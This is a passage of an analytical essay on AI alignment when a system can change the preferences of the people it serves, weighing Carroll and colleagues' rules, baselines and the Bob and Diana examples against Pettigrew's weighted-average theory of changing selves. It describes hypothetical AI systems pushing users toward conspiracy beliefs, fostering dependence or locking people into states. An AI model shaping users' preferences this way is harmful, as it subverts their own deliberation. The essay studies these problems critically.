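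Vetoes like the poet's support the triviality claim better than Kanwal and Tran's argument for it does. $\Theta$ includes even the selves that could arise only under policies the system would never adopt. Suppose an assistant could turn Alice against AI so thoroughly that she would rate any help from it below no help at all. That possible Alice would then have a veto over an ordinary restaurant booking today, even if the assistant had no intention of producing her. The model excludes her only if the assistant is unable to produce her.

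Requiring approval from another possible self can rule out a policy but can never make a rejected one acceptable. A system that is better at changing people must satisfy more possible selves, so it is more likely that at least one of them wants nothing from it. ParetoUD might allow a weak system with a narrow task to do a good deal, but I expect it would allow a very persuasive general assistant to do almost nothing.

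Measuring approval is also difficult, because the designers would need the ratings of selves the person has never been. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning such ratings from a large and varied group of people, assuming that people in the same state of mind rate things alike. To find out what the influenced Bob would want, the designers would ask actual conspiracy theorists. But ratings are noisy, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. If a policy were slightly better than inaction for each of 20 selves, and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of getting the sign wrong, the policy would pass all 20 only about 36% of the time.

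A designer could accept that the rule permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues remark that if no action is unambiguously good, that may be a reason to reconsider whether to build the system at all. This seems right for a product whose only function is to show Bob conspiracy theories. It is less convincing for a tutor that only one of a pupil's possible selves, a resentful one, would veto. Anyone who wants the rule to permit more than inaction has to change part of it.

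### Counting fewer selves

The obvious change is to remove some of the vetoes. A designer could count only selves that the person is reasonably likely to become, which would exclude the Alice who hates AI. But the designer would have to choose how likely is likely enough. The probability also depends on what the system does, so the designer would have to assume a policy in order to decide which selves may veto it.

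The criterion could instead count only the selves that natural evolution would produce, which excludes anyone the system could create. This gives the expected answer when starting from natural Bob but does badly with Derek. The unhappy poet is no longer counted, so only ambitious Derek is left, and ParetoUD now recommends pushing him into poetry. The natural shifts rule selected the same plan. Both rules fail because they exclude the self who will live with the result, on the ground that the system created him.

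Another option is to exclude selves that result from an illegitimate change. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests that alignment might ignore such changes, but also shows how hard they are to recognise. Some participants relied on fewer features of the cases in later sessions. A designer might want to disregard this change if they were no longer weighing all the information, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, their later answers would deserve more respect than the earlier ones. The designer couldn't tell which had happened from their choices alone.

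In Bob's case, the outcome depends entirely on which self is excluded. The system does nothing, as before, if influenced Bob is excluded, but it exposes Bob to conspiracy theories at every step if natural Bob is excluded. Most people would exclude influenced Bob because of what they think of conspiracy theories and how he came to believe them, but his ratings contain no information about either.

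### A different baseline

As with the news feed, it is often unclear what counts as inaction. Researchers who measure how social media algorithms amplify content face the same difficulty, since they need a neutral feed for comparison. Carroll and colleagues report that a feed in reverse chronological order may be the most common choice. Other studies have used a different recommender system, random recommendations or no platform at all. Results for the same algorithm can differ depending on the baseline.

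The choice of baseline matters a great deal for UD. Suppose Bob's current platform shows him conspiracy theories in five of every ten steps, and the designers of a new system take that platform as the baseline. That baseline scores −450 with natural Bob and 0 with influenced Bob. A new system that never showed him conspiracy theories would score 100 and −1,000, so influenced Bob would lose 1,000 points and block it. Natural Bob would block any increase in exposures. Only policies that average five exposures pass. In this model, ParetoUD keeps the average number of exposures at whatever baseline the designers choose, because the two Bobs want opposite things.

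Even plain inaction can mean two things. Formally, it is a policy of taking the "do nothing" action at every step, but Carroll and colleagues also describe the baseline as a world in which the system does not exist. For a person who has come to rely on a therapy chatbot, having it suddenly stop replying may be much worse than never having had it. If developers test the chatbot against silence every month, one that makes its users more dependent will pass more easily each time.

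Kanwal and Tran argue that the right baseline depends on the setting. Their own proposal limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences compared with a reference policy, and they suggest that in education the reference might be a human tutor. Using a human tutor as the baseline for UD would raise the standard enough that doing nothing would usually fail, which answers the complaint about triviality. But an AI tutor that was a little worse than a human one and far better than nothing would also fail, and that is a poor reason to withhold it from a pupil who can't afford a human tutor.

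They also think that a baseline of no intervention works for limiting manipulation but is inadequate where a person's existing path already contains serious harm, as with addiction, discrimination or violence. For example, a gambler's habit may be going to get worse if nobody steps in. Under UD, if the committed gambler he will become would rather be left alone than have any of the help on offer, that later self can veto all of it, including help the man wants today. A baseline in which he receives decent treatment would prevent this, but to choose it the designer must already have decided that his current path is bad.

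### Accepting a small loss

A designer could instead keep all the selves and the baseline but allow each self a limited loss $\varepsilon$:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) - \varepsilon$$

This would prevent a self with a trivial complaint from blocking a large benefit for everyone else. But a common $\varepsilon$ brings back the comparison between scales that UD was meant to avoid. In Bob's case, an $\varepsilon$ of 110 points permits one exposure. If natural Bob had expressed the same preferences in numbers ten times as large, the same $\varepsilon$ would permit only a tenth of an exposure on average.

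The allowance could instead be a share of the gap between each self's best and worst policies. For natural Bob over ten steps, that gap is 1,100 points, so a 5% allowance is 55 points, equivalent to a 50% chance of one exposure. Changing the units no longer matters. But this treats every self's full range as equally important, even when a self cares very little about anything the system does.

It is also unclear what period the allowance should cover. If it applies to each conversation, small losses can add up over a year to something the person would never have accepted. If it applies to a lifetime, the system needs a record of how much other systems have already used. Some losses also seem wrong to impose at any size. Natural Bob might reasonably refuse to be made into a conspiracy theorist even once, however few points he attached to it.

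### Choosing among the policies that pass

When ParetoUD leaves several policies, it does not rank them. Taylor's system could recommend cooking, recommend teaching, or toss a coin between them, and all three options are efficient. Carroll and colleagues leave the choice arbitrary but suggest that later work could use rules from social choice theory to divide the gains over inaction fairly among the selves. Such a rule becomes important once the system can do something useful, but it would not help in Bob's original case, where there is nothing left to choose between.

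Suppose the system can also run errands for Bob. Errands don't make him a conspiracy theorist, and both Bobs rate a step of errands 20 points higher than a step of inaction, so ten steps gain each of them 200 points. If the system replaces one of those steps with a conspiracy theory, natural Bob's gain falls to 70 and influenced Bob's rises to 380. Both Bobs are still better off than under inaction, and neither plan dominates the other, so ParetoUD accepts both plans.

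UD looks too permissive here. Natural Bob would prefer the errands without the conspiracy theory, and the system could easily provide that. But UD requires only that the whole package be better than nothing, so a system can offset harmful influence with useful service. Because real assistants do many useful things, they could offset a lot of harmful influence.

If the system replaces $k$ steps of errands on average, natural Bob gains $200 - 130k$ and influenced Bob gains $200 + 180k$. UD allows any $k$ up to about 1.5. Three familiar ways of dividing the gains then give different answers:

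- Maximising the sum of the two gains selects the most exposure that UD allows, about 1.5 steps in ten, and natural Bob ends up with no gain at all.
- Maximising their product, a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining, selects about 0.2 steps.
- Maximising the smaller of the two gains selects none.

The first and third rules compare points across the two selves, so rescaling one Bob's ratings can change their results. Nash's rule avoids this problem, but it still treats the two Bobs as bargainers with equal standing. It exposes natural Bob to conspiracy theories about once every 47 steps to give influenced Bob a share of the gains, even if influenced Bob would never exist without that exposure.

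## Two identical models with opposite verdicts

Most people side with natural Bob for reasons that are not in his model. Carroll and colleagues tell a second story with an identical model, and many people take the opposite side.

Diana is tired and doomscrolling on her couch. At each step, her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, after which she is energised, or do nothing, after which she is tired. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her at every step, even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

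| | Trainer does nothing | Trainer nudges Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trial of one such trainer, Bloom, an exercise app with a language-model coach. People who had the coach spent five times as long in the app as the comparison group but were about equally active. They also reported enjoying exercise more and believing more firmly that it was good for them. So the coach seems to have changed people's attitudes toward exercise more than how much they exercised.

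### Why the numbers can't give both answers

Suppose it is right to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. Replacing "natural Bob" with "tired Diana", "influenced Bob" with "energised Diana" and "influence" with "nudge" turns Bob's model into Diana's. The transitions, ratings and starting self are the same. A rule that depends only on these must therefore treat the two cases alike, so if it selects inaction for Bob, it also selects inaction for Diana.

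The rules discussed so far show this. Every rule that protects natural Bob, including ParetoUD, leaves Diana on the couch. Real-time reward (from three steps up) and the last-self rule get her off the couch, but they are also the two that influence Bob. A more sophisticated formula would not help if it used the same inputs.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a single correct answer, the model's mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it. Kanwal and Tran make the related complaint that defining alignment as satisfying expressed preferences leaves no way to distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want.

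Carroll and colleagues also imagine one larger model in which the system starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's, and they claim that any objective will go wrong in at least one of the two. This is too strong as stated, because the larger model has four selves with different labels, so a designer could write an objective that uses natural Bob's ratings in one half and energised Diana's in the other. They concede that ad hoc objectives can handle simple examples. But the designer has to choose which self to favour before writing such an objective. That is manageable for two cases, but a social media feed can shift people's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties, and nobody could list the favoured self for every such change in advance.

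### Perhaps tired Diana is right

One could deny that the verdicts differ. Carroll and colleagues adopt them only for the sake of argument, and they worry that nudging Diana against her wishes is paternalistic. They rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. If tired Diana's wishes should be respected, inaction is right in both cases and a single rule can cover them.

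This removes the example but leaves most of the argument intact. Someone who is certain about Bob but undecided about Diana already treats the cases differently, for a reason that isn't in the numbers. Other stories also fit the table. For example, a patient might refuse reminders to take her medicine whenever she is off it, but want them while she is on it, especially for the days when she would refuse. With the same ratings, her model is identical to Bob's, but fewer people would side with her unmedicated self.

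*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) discusses a similar pair of cases from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. In one, someone comfortable on the sofa on a winter's night goes for a run because they'll be glad they did, which seems reasonable. In the other, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but this is a bad reason not to wait. In both cases the person prefers one option beforehand and would approve of the other afterwards, but the later approval carries weight only in the first case.

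The runner, unlike Diana, has no trainer. Pettigrew points out that people can be glad they made a choice without being glad that somebody nudged them into it, for example because they want to direct their own lives. If designers asked energised Diana whether she was glad she had worked out, they might record 100 for a nudge she resented.

### Perhaps the model is incomplete

A more natural objection is that the model should include anything relevant to the verdict. If two cases call for different behaviour but have the same model, the modeller has left something out.

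Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly relies on this incompleteness, but they doubt that designers can repair it in practice. To ensure the ratings reflect everything relevant, designers would need the person's "true" reward function, if one exists. They could try to infer it from the person's biased answers, but that requires knowing the biases, and earlier work has shown that learning biases and values together from behaviour is impossible in general. Or they could put the person into a state of mind in which the answers need no correction, but that would make the person a kind of ideal observer, which in the philosopher Roderick Firth's version has to be omniscient.

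These replies show that a complete model is out of reach, but not that a better one wouldn't help. For instance, it would be easy to add whether Diana signed up for the trainer. The designer would still have to decide how much her signature should count.

Their other reply is that comparing the strength of Diana's and Bob's feelings only makes sense if different selves share a scale. This answers the objection that it seems contrived for Diana's ratings to match Bob's exactly, since her annoyance at a nudge is surely milder than his horror at becoming a conspiracy theorist. Suppose tired Diana rates being left alone 1 and a nudge 0, while energised Diana rates them 0 and 1,000. If the scales are not comparable, a designer can rescale each separately, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Multiplying tired Diana's ratings by 110 and subtracting 100 gives 10 and −100. Dividing energised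 Diana's by 5 and subtracting 100 gives −100 and 100, so all four ratings now match Bob's.

The same conversion works for any two selves who disagree in this direction about these two actions. So only people who accept comparisons between selves, and can find the common scale, can separate the cases by pointing to how mild Diana's annoyance is.

A parallel argument about personal autonomy involves an even closer match. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) discusses "psychological twins", two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. According to the theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls coherentist, people govern themselves if their motives fit their own point of view, however they acquired that point of view. Under these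 theories, both twins are autonomous.

Defenders of such theories can accept this result, much as one can accept that tired Diana should get her way. Or they can look for something the brainwashed twin must lack, such as the ability to reflect critically on her own values. Weimer answers that the brainwashers could leave this ability intact and make the implanted values so central that their victim judges everything else by them. He thinks only the twins' histories can distinguish them.

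Bob and Diana are easier to tell apart because their minds differ. Influenced Bob presumably has false beliefs about the world, while energised Diana may not be wrong about anything. A fuller description of each self would help distinguish them, but not two Dianas who had identical moods and opinions, only one of whom had acquired hers through deception.

### Two repairs that leave the choice open

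A model can treat the self as part of the state, so that a single reward function rates every move. Diana's case shows that this still leaves open who decides the ratings.

That function must assign a single number to the move in which the trainer nudges tired Diana and she becomes energised. Tired Diana rates the move −100, and energised Diana rates it 100. Using the rating of the self at the start of each step gives real-time reward, while using the rating of the self at the end gives, over a single step, the last-self rule. The designer could also enter 0, or −100,000. The enlarged model gives no reason to prefer any of these numbers.

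A theorem by Carroll and colleagues can give a similar false hope. For any objective $U(\xi)$ that assigns a score to a whole course of events $\xi$, there is an ordinary Markov decision process, with one fixed reward function, in which exactly the same policies are best. The proof constructs this process by including the full history of earlier states, selves and actions in each state. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is $U(\xi)$. Every course of events then gets the same score as before, so the ranking of policies does not change.

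In this sense every problem with changing preferences is equivalent to one with fixed preferences. But the construction needs $U$ as an input. The final payment over three steps, starting with tired Diana, would be as follows.

| Who rates | Trainer never nudges | Trainer always nudges |
|---|---|---|
| First self | 30 | −300 |
| Self at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Last self | 30 | 300 |

Each row gives an ordinary fixed-reward problem, and the best policy in the first row is the opposite of the best policy in the other two. The theorem is useful to someone who has already chosen a row, because standard methods then apply. It does not cover UD, which compares policies with inaction instead of scoring courses of events.

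### Selves that outbid each other

Natural Bob could not protect himself from real-time reward by rating exposure lower, because influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in response. Diana's two selves can likewise counter each other's ratings with more extreme ones.

Let tired Diana rate a nudge $-a$ and energised Diana rate it $b$, with the other ratings as before. Over ten steps, constant nudging scores $-a + 9b$ and inaction scores 100, so inaction wins when

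$$a > 9b - 100.$$

With $b = 100$, tired Diana needs $a$ to be above 800, and she might report 900. Nudging then scores 0, and she gets her evening on the couch. But energised Diana can raise $b$ to 112, which brings nudging to 108. Tired Diana then reports 1,000, and energised Diana reports 123. Each can always reverse the result by raising her own number, so the reports never settle. Energised Diana needs smaller increases because her rating counts nine times and tired Diana's counts once.

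Carroll and colleagues call this strategic voting. It matters even if Diana isn't devious, because people exaggerate when they are annoyed, and a designer who sees a rating of −900 can't tell whether it reflects a strong feeling or a wish to win.

Limiting the scale would prevent any one Diana from gaining influence by inflating her ratings. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a person deciding over time as several selves with conflicting interests, and adjusts each self's utility according to its best and worst alternatives. If each Diana's better action counts as 1 and her worse action as 0, multiplying all her ratings by a thousand changes nothing. Real-time reward then gives inaction 10 points over ten steps and constant nudging 9, because only the first nudge goes against the wishes of the self who receives it.

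The limit keeps the system from influencing Bob in his natural state, and it leaves Diana on the couch. If Bob is already a believer when the system first encounters him, however, continued exposure scores 10 and stopping scores 9. The adjusted rule therefore keeps people in whatever state they start in, which is lock-in. With the original numbers, the same model favoured constant influence, so the choice of scale determines the outcome.

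### Facts that could separate the cases

Anyone who wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana has to use facts that are not in the table. An obvious one is how the change came about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes harm in the process of manipulation from harm in the outcome. The process is always harmful because it subverts a person's own deliberation, even if the outcome is harmless. A trainer that got Diana to exercise by lying to her about having a heart condition could leave her fit and grateful, with all her ratings unchanged, and would still have wronged her.

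It also matters whether Diana consented. She may have asked for a trainer that would pester her on evenings like this, or her employer may have installed it without asking her. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, argues that influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. It is less clear whether Diana's refusal when tired should cancel what she agreed to when rested.

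One could also ask what each self would think with better information. Influenced Bob might drop his ratings after checking the evidence, but Diana's two selves could know all about exercise and still disagree.

The strength of each self's feelings would also count, if there is a common scale for measuring it. For example, natural Bob may be appalled while tired Diana is only irritated.

Finally, what the system was engaged to do matters. Tan and colleagues look to an AI system's social role for standards of alignment. A personal trainer who never urged a client to exercise would be bad at the job, but hardly anyone opens a news feed to have it change their mind about the moon landings.

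## Weighted averages over past, present and future selves

Each rule so far has either let only some of a person's selves decide or given every self a veto. Another approach is to count every self but give them different weights, which can depend on facts missing from Diana's table. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, develops a theory of this kind for people making decisions about their own lives.

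Pettigrew is mainly concerned with what the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called *big decisions*, such as whether to become a parent or emigrate. These choices can change a person's core values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that do this *personally transformative*. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of the theory, Pettigrew compares a person to a group whose members take turns making the decisions. The present self decides for now, but its choices affect later selves, so it owes them some consideration.

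### The rule

One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now rates police work 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and rate police work 10 and conservation 1. If she chooses conservation, her ratings will stay the same.

Suppose Aneri's present self has weight $\alpha$, her future self has weight $1-\alpha$, and her past selves have none. Joining the police is then worth $3\alpha + 10(1-\alpha)$, and conservation is worth 5. She should join the police if $\alpha$ is below 5/7, or about 0.71. The future police officer's low opinion of conservation isn't included, because Aneri never becomes that officer if she chooses conservation.

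The general rule is to choose the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \,\|\, a) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a,s).$$

- $s$ is one way the world and the person's values could develop.
- $P(s \,\|\, a)$ is how likely the person now thinks $s$ is, supposing they choose $a$.
- $U_{s,i}(a,s)$ is the rating that the self at time $i$ gives to that whole outcome.
- $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the weight of that self. The weights within each $s$ add up to 1.

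The rule averages values but uses only present beliefs. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will feel sure they are floating in outer space, but that is no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew argues that a person's selves at different times share the goal of having true beliefs, so the present self can treat the other selves' beliefs as evidence and then rely on its own best estimate. He doesn't think the selves share a goal like this for their values, so a self could complain of unfairness if the decision ignored its values.

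### Three simpler answers

Averaging would be unnecessary if values never really changed. Someone who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, whatever day they place the order. They value the pleasure of eating on both days, and only the food that gives it changes. One rival theory treats every apparent change of values like this. In its most natural version, people always value getting what they endorse at the time, and the best life is the one with the most of this in total, added up over all its moments. This version is close to real-time reward.

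Pettigrew objects that this rival gives no weight to what a person values now, and would require Aneri to transform herself for any gain in later satisfaction. It also gives the wrong answer for Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but will stop caring as soon as she finishes it. She would never have what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it seems rational for her to write the book. This problem disappears if each self rates the whole life rather than only the present moment, but the rival then becomes a version of Pettigrew's own rule with equal weights.

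Another rival theory holds that there is one true set of values, and that people whose values change have changed their opinion about what it contains. Other selves' values would then be evidence about the true values, just as their beliefs are evidence about the world. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others, but he finds it implausible that there is an exact fact about how much better health is than education, or a life among books than a life in nature, as this theory requires.

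He also considers deferring to meta-preferences, a view he finds close to Ullmann-Margalit's. This suits a very serious person who wishes he valued frivolity a little more. But meta-preferences often change along with the preferences they are about, and when the two conflict, a person could just as reasonably revise the meta-preference.

### Why an average?

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from people's attitudes than it needs to be. He sets five conditions on how to measure that distance. For instance, adding an item on which two people agree must not change the distance between them, and if they rank two options in the same order, swapping those options in one person's ranking must increase it. Only straight-line distance, and measures that rank distances in the same way, meet all five conditions. A theorem then shows that weighted averages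 are the only compromises for which no alternative is closer to everyone.

In Bob's case, natural Bob's ratings of inaction and influence form the point (10, −100), and influenced Bob's form (−100, 100). A designer might propose (0, 0) as a neutral compromise, which is about 100 points from natural Bob's ratings and 141 from influenced Bob's. The compromise (−35, −19), which gives influenced Bob about 40% of the weight, is closer to both, at about 93 and 136 points respectively.

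This "neutral" compromise ranks the two actions equally, whereas the closer one ranks influencing Bob higher. Another point on the line between the two Bobs would rank leaving him alone higher, and the theorem doesn't determine which point to use. Pettigrew also concedes that other ways of combining attitudes have attractive features that averaging lacks, so one good feature isn't enough to show that averaging is the right method.

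### What the weights do to Bob

Suppose influenced Bob has a fixed weight $w$ and natural Bob has $1-w$, whatever the system does. Per step, influence is worth $200w - 100$ and inaction is worth $10 - 110w$. Influence wins if

$$w > \frac{110}{310} \approx 0.35.$$

This calculation counts influenced Bob's dislike of inaction even if he never exists, whereas Pettigrew's formula counts only the selves that exist in each outcome. If the system leaves natural Bob alone, every self is natural Bob, so inaction is worth 10 per step. Constant influence is still worth $200w - 100$, so it is now better than inaction only if $w$ is above 0.55.

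That higher threshold offers less protection than it seems to. If Bob's self at each step has equal weight, influenced Bob has 2/3 of the weight over three steps and 9/10 over ten. Constant influence therefore beats inaction over three or more steps, just as it does under real-time reward.

### Putting different selves on one scale

The thresholds also depend on the scale of each self's ratings. If influenced Bob expressed the same preferences as −200 and 200, the fixed-weight threshold would fall to 110/510, or about 0.22. Doubling one self's ratings doesn't change the preferences they represent, so a weight has no meaning until both selves' ratings use the same unit.

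They also need the same zero. Adding 100 to both of influenced Bob's ratings doesn't change the result of the fixed-weight calculation, because it raises both options equally. Under Pettigrew's formula, the same addition lowers the threshold from 0.55 to about 0.37, because the extra points count only in the outcome where influenced Bob exists, which makes creating him look better.

One way to get a common scale is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his 0 and raises his rating of a lemon ice cream, although he enjoys it no more than before. The economist John Harsanyi proposed imagining oneself as each person in each outcome and then ranking the results. This is hardest when the other self has very different values, as in the cases at issue here.

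A preference that hasn't changed might help put Aneri's preferences at different times on a common scale. As a police officer, she may still like chocolate ice cream better than vanilla by the same margin, which would fix the unit of that scale. It wouldn't fix the zero, because every complete outcome also includes her career, and her ratings of careers have changed.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change in one rating with a gap between two others. In Bob's case, conversion lowers his rating of inaction from 10 to −100, a drop of 110. Natural Bob's ratings of inaction and influence also differ by 110. If Bob can recognise that the two differences are equal, he has placed one of his new ratings on his old scale, and a second comparison would place the other.

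Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people. But it requires Bob to remember accurately how he used to feel, and a system deciding whether to convert him would need an answer he could give only after being influenced.

### How much should each self count?

Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves the weights almost entirely open, but he discusses considerations that can make some weights more reasonable than others.

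#### Past selves

Parfit wrote that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He asked whether this gave him a reason to write poems after the desire had gone. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

Pettigrew disagrees. His example is Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician and recently lost all interest in it. She now wants to study physics, and has a university place partly because her earlier selves gave up time with friends to study. He compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own pursuits to educate her. Roshni may reasonably let her grandmother's hopes influence whether she goes to university, and Blandine may do the same with the hopes of her earlier selves. Pettigrew goes further and argues that someone who justly benefits from such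 sacrifices *must* give some weight to the wishes of those who made them, and more weight the greater the sacrifice.

The cases differ because the grandmother died with her values intact, while Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its values for as long as it existed. This reply treats selves almost as separate people, which Brandt need not accept.

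Some apparent changes of value may not be real changes. Parfit and James Griffin offered the case of a lifelong atheist who, on his deathbed, wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that the man still has his old values and is tempted to act against them out of terror. If so, his present values already count against calling the priest, and there is no need to give weight to his past selves.

#### Future selves

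To weight future selves, Pettigrew builds on Parfit's idea that people have most reason to care about the selves they are most closely connected to. Two selves can be connected through shared memories and beliefs, or through shared values. Since distant selves usually share less with the present one, a person may give them less weight. Pettigrew doesn't require equal weights, because they could make people act on values they don't recognise as theirs and so alienate them from their own decisions.

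#### "I'll be glad I did it"

Future gladness is a poor guide to these weights. It can mislead, as in the earlier case of Deborah, who would be glad to have conceived too early, and sometimes it gives no answer. Cheragh, for example, is considering writing a novel that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards and make her wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

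A weighted average can settle whether someone should write a novel she will later regret writing. Suppose she now rates writing it 8 and not writing it 5, but would later rate having written it 3. With equal weights, writing it is worth 5.5, so she should write it. If her later self gets 70% of the weight, writing it is worth only 4.5, so she shouldn't.

### Rating a life before living it

All these calculations require ratings from selves that don't exist yet. Paul argues that some experiences are also *epistemically transformative*, meaning that people learn something from them that they couldn't learn any other way. Someone who has never seen red can't know what seeing it is like, however much they read about colour. If becoming a parent is like this for some people, they can't know beforehand how much they will value it, so they can't calculate whether to do it.

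Pettigrew and others reply that people can treat their own future ratings as uncertain, just as they treat the weather. Suppose that 30% of parents rate parenthood −12, 60% rate it 3 and 10% rate it 10. Someone with no better information can expect

$$0.3(-12) + 0.6(3) + 0.1(10) = -0.8,$$

and compare this with their rating of a life without children.

Paul answers that a decision made this way would be inauthentic, because it rests on other people's testimony rather than the person's own sense of what the life would be like. Pettigrew accepts that limited statistics don't justify precise probabilities, but he thinks better-supported estimates can guide a decision. An AI system would depend heavily on such estimates. Carroll and colleagues suggest the same method, learning a possible self's ratings from people already in that state of mind. Paul's objection seems stronger when a machine applies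 this method to someone who hasn't asked for it.

### Objections to the weights

In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) argues that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance because it constrains the weights so little. She discusses Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that once he retires he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to selves closer to his present one favours charity. But by the same reasoning Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction, would have reason to commit to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better. The theory allows this too, so it can accommodate almost any decision after the fact. She adds that no work in decision theory can do much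 better.

Carroll and colleagues object that weights that reset as time passes can make plans inconsistent. Suppose Fernando always gives his present self 70% of the weight, and each self rates its favourite use of the money 10 and the other 0. Charity beats portraits by 7 to 3 before he retires, and the scores reverse afterwards. If the arrangement were reversible, he might pay a fee to set it up and another to cancel it, and end up poorer with nothing changed. Pettigrew discusses a related objection from the philosopher Arif Ahmed and answers that being open to exploitation doesn't make a person irrational.

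That is a fair defence of Fernando, whose values really have changed. It is less reassuring when applied to an AI system, which can affect whose values count as present. Fixed weights would remove the inconsistency, but someone would have to choose them at the start.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest that a person's present ratings may already include whatever weight they want to give their other selves. Tired Diana might say −100 after taking into account that she will be glad of the exercise. Averaging in energised Diana's rating would then count that gladness twice. Pettigrew addresses this by distinguishing *local* utilities, which record what a self values at the time, from *decision-making* utilities, which result from weighing all the selves. But a designer who sees only the number −100 can't tell which kind of utility it is.

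The result can even depend on how finely someone describes the options. Pettigrew illustrates this with two people, Maura and Noni, considering a film called *Washington*. Each would rate one kind of film 3 and the other −5, and each is 75% confident that *Washington* is the kind they like. Both therefore expect a value of 1 from seeing it, compared with 0 for staying at home. But their tastes are opposite, so whichever kind of film it is, their average rating is −1, which is worse than staying at home.

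The same thing can happen between selves. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. A person can roughly do this for one big decision, but an assistant would have to do it for every self its user might become.

### Changing someone else

Someone choosing for themselves may favour their present values because the life is theirs and they will live with the result. A company that sets the weights for its users lacks that justification, and it may earn more if influenced Bob gets a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.54. The freedom to choose the weights, which Burri finds unhelpful to Fernando, is therefore more worrying when a system's designers have it.

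Writers on *nudges* have looked for a test to apply when influencing others. A nudge steers people's choices without removing any options, for example by listing healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, hold that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In Pettigrew's account, a nudge passes their test if people would assent afterwards, given full information, time to reflect and no biases.

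This test works badly when a nudge changes what people value. If a government pushes a contentedly child-free man into adopting, he may come to love the child and approve of the push, even if it involved months of emotional blackmail. Pettigrew considers a stronger test, which requires approval both before and after the nudge. This rules out pushing the child-free man, but Pettigrew and the philosopher Krister Bykvist each describe a case where the stronger test fails too.

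Suppose a woman rates parenthood 10 and a child-free life 9. If she becomes a parent, she will rate them 2 and 1. She prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards it passes a test based on which option she prefers at each time. But the nudge takes her from a life she would have continued to rate 9 to one she will rate 2.

A weighted average can account for this loss. If her later self has weight $w$, becoming a parent is worth $10(1-w) + 2w$, which beats 9 only if $w$ is less than 1/8. The average gives a similar answer for Charlie, whom UD allowed a system to frighten into drinking more water. Left alone, he rates his days −1. If the system frightens him, his original self rates the result 0 and his anxious self rates it −5, so the fright is worthwhile only if the anxious self has less than 1/5 of the weight.

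But averaging can also favor influence that no self wants. In an earlier example, a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and after being influenced would rate them 25 and 20, so both selves prefer inaction. Leaving the person alone is worth 5, while constant influence is worth $20w$, where $w$ is the changed self's weight, so influence wins once $w$ exceeds one quarter. A person might be free to transform themselves to get higher ratings, but that hardly entitles anyone else to do it to them.

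Requiring influence to pass both tests would rule out all these cases. It would also leave Diana on the couch, since tired Diana doesn't approve beforehand.

### Bob and Diana

Pettigrew's rule can treat Bob and Diana differently because it uses information that isn't in their shared table. It uses the weights, and it separates values from beliefs, whereas a DR-MDP combines values and beliefs in a single rating.

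Suppose influenced Bob enjoys the conspiracy theories only because he thinks they are true. He would rate hearing them 100 if they were true and −100 if they were false. Natural Bob gives them a 1% chance of being true. If we use natural Bob's beliefs, exposure scores −98 even by influenced Bob's values, so the system should leave Bob alone whatever the weights. But if influenced Bob likes the theories for the company they bring him, the answer again depends on whether influenced Bob has more than 0.55 of the weight.

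If the system first meets Bob when he already believes the conspiracy theory, the rule does badly. Continued exposure produces only selves who rate it 100, while stopping can never score more than 10 per step. Only his earlier, natural selves could change the result, and they would need more than 45% of the weight even if the present Bob had none. If the present Bob had 20%, they would need more than 56%. Unless the designers give Bob's past selves that much weight or reject his present beliefs as irrational, the system keeps him a believer.

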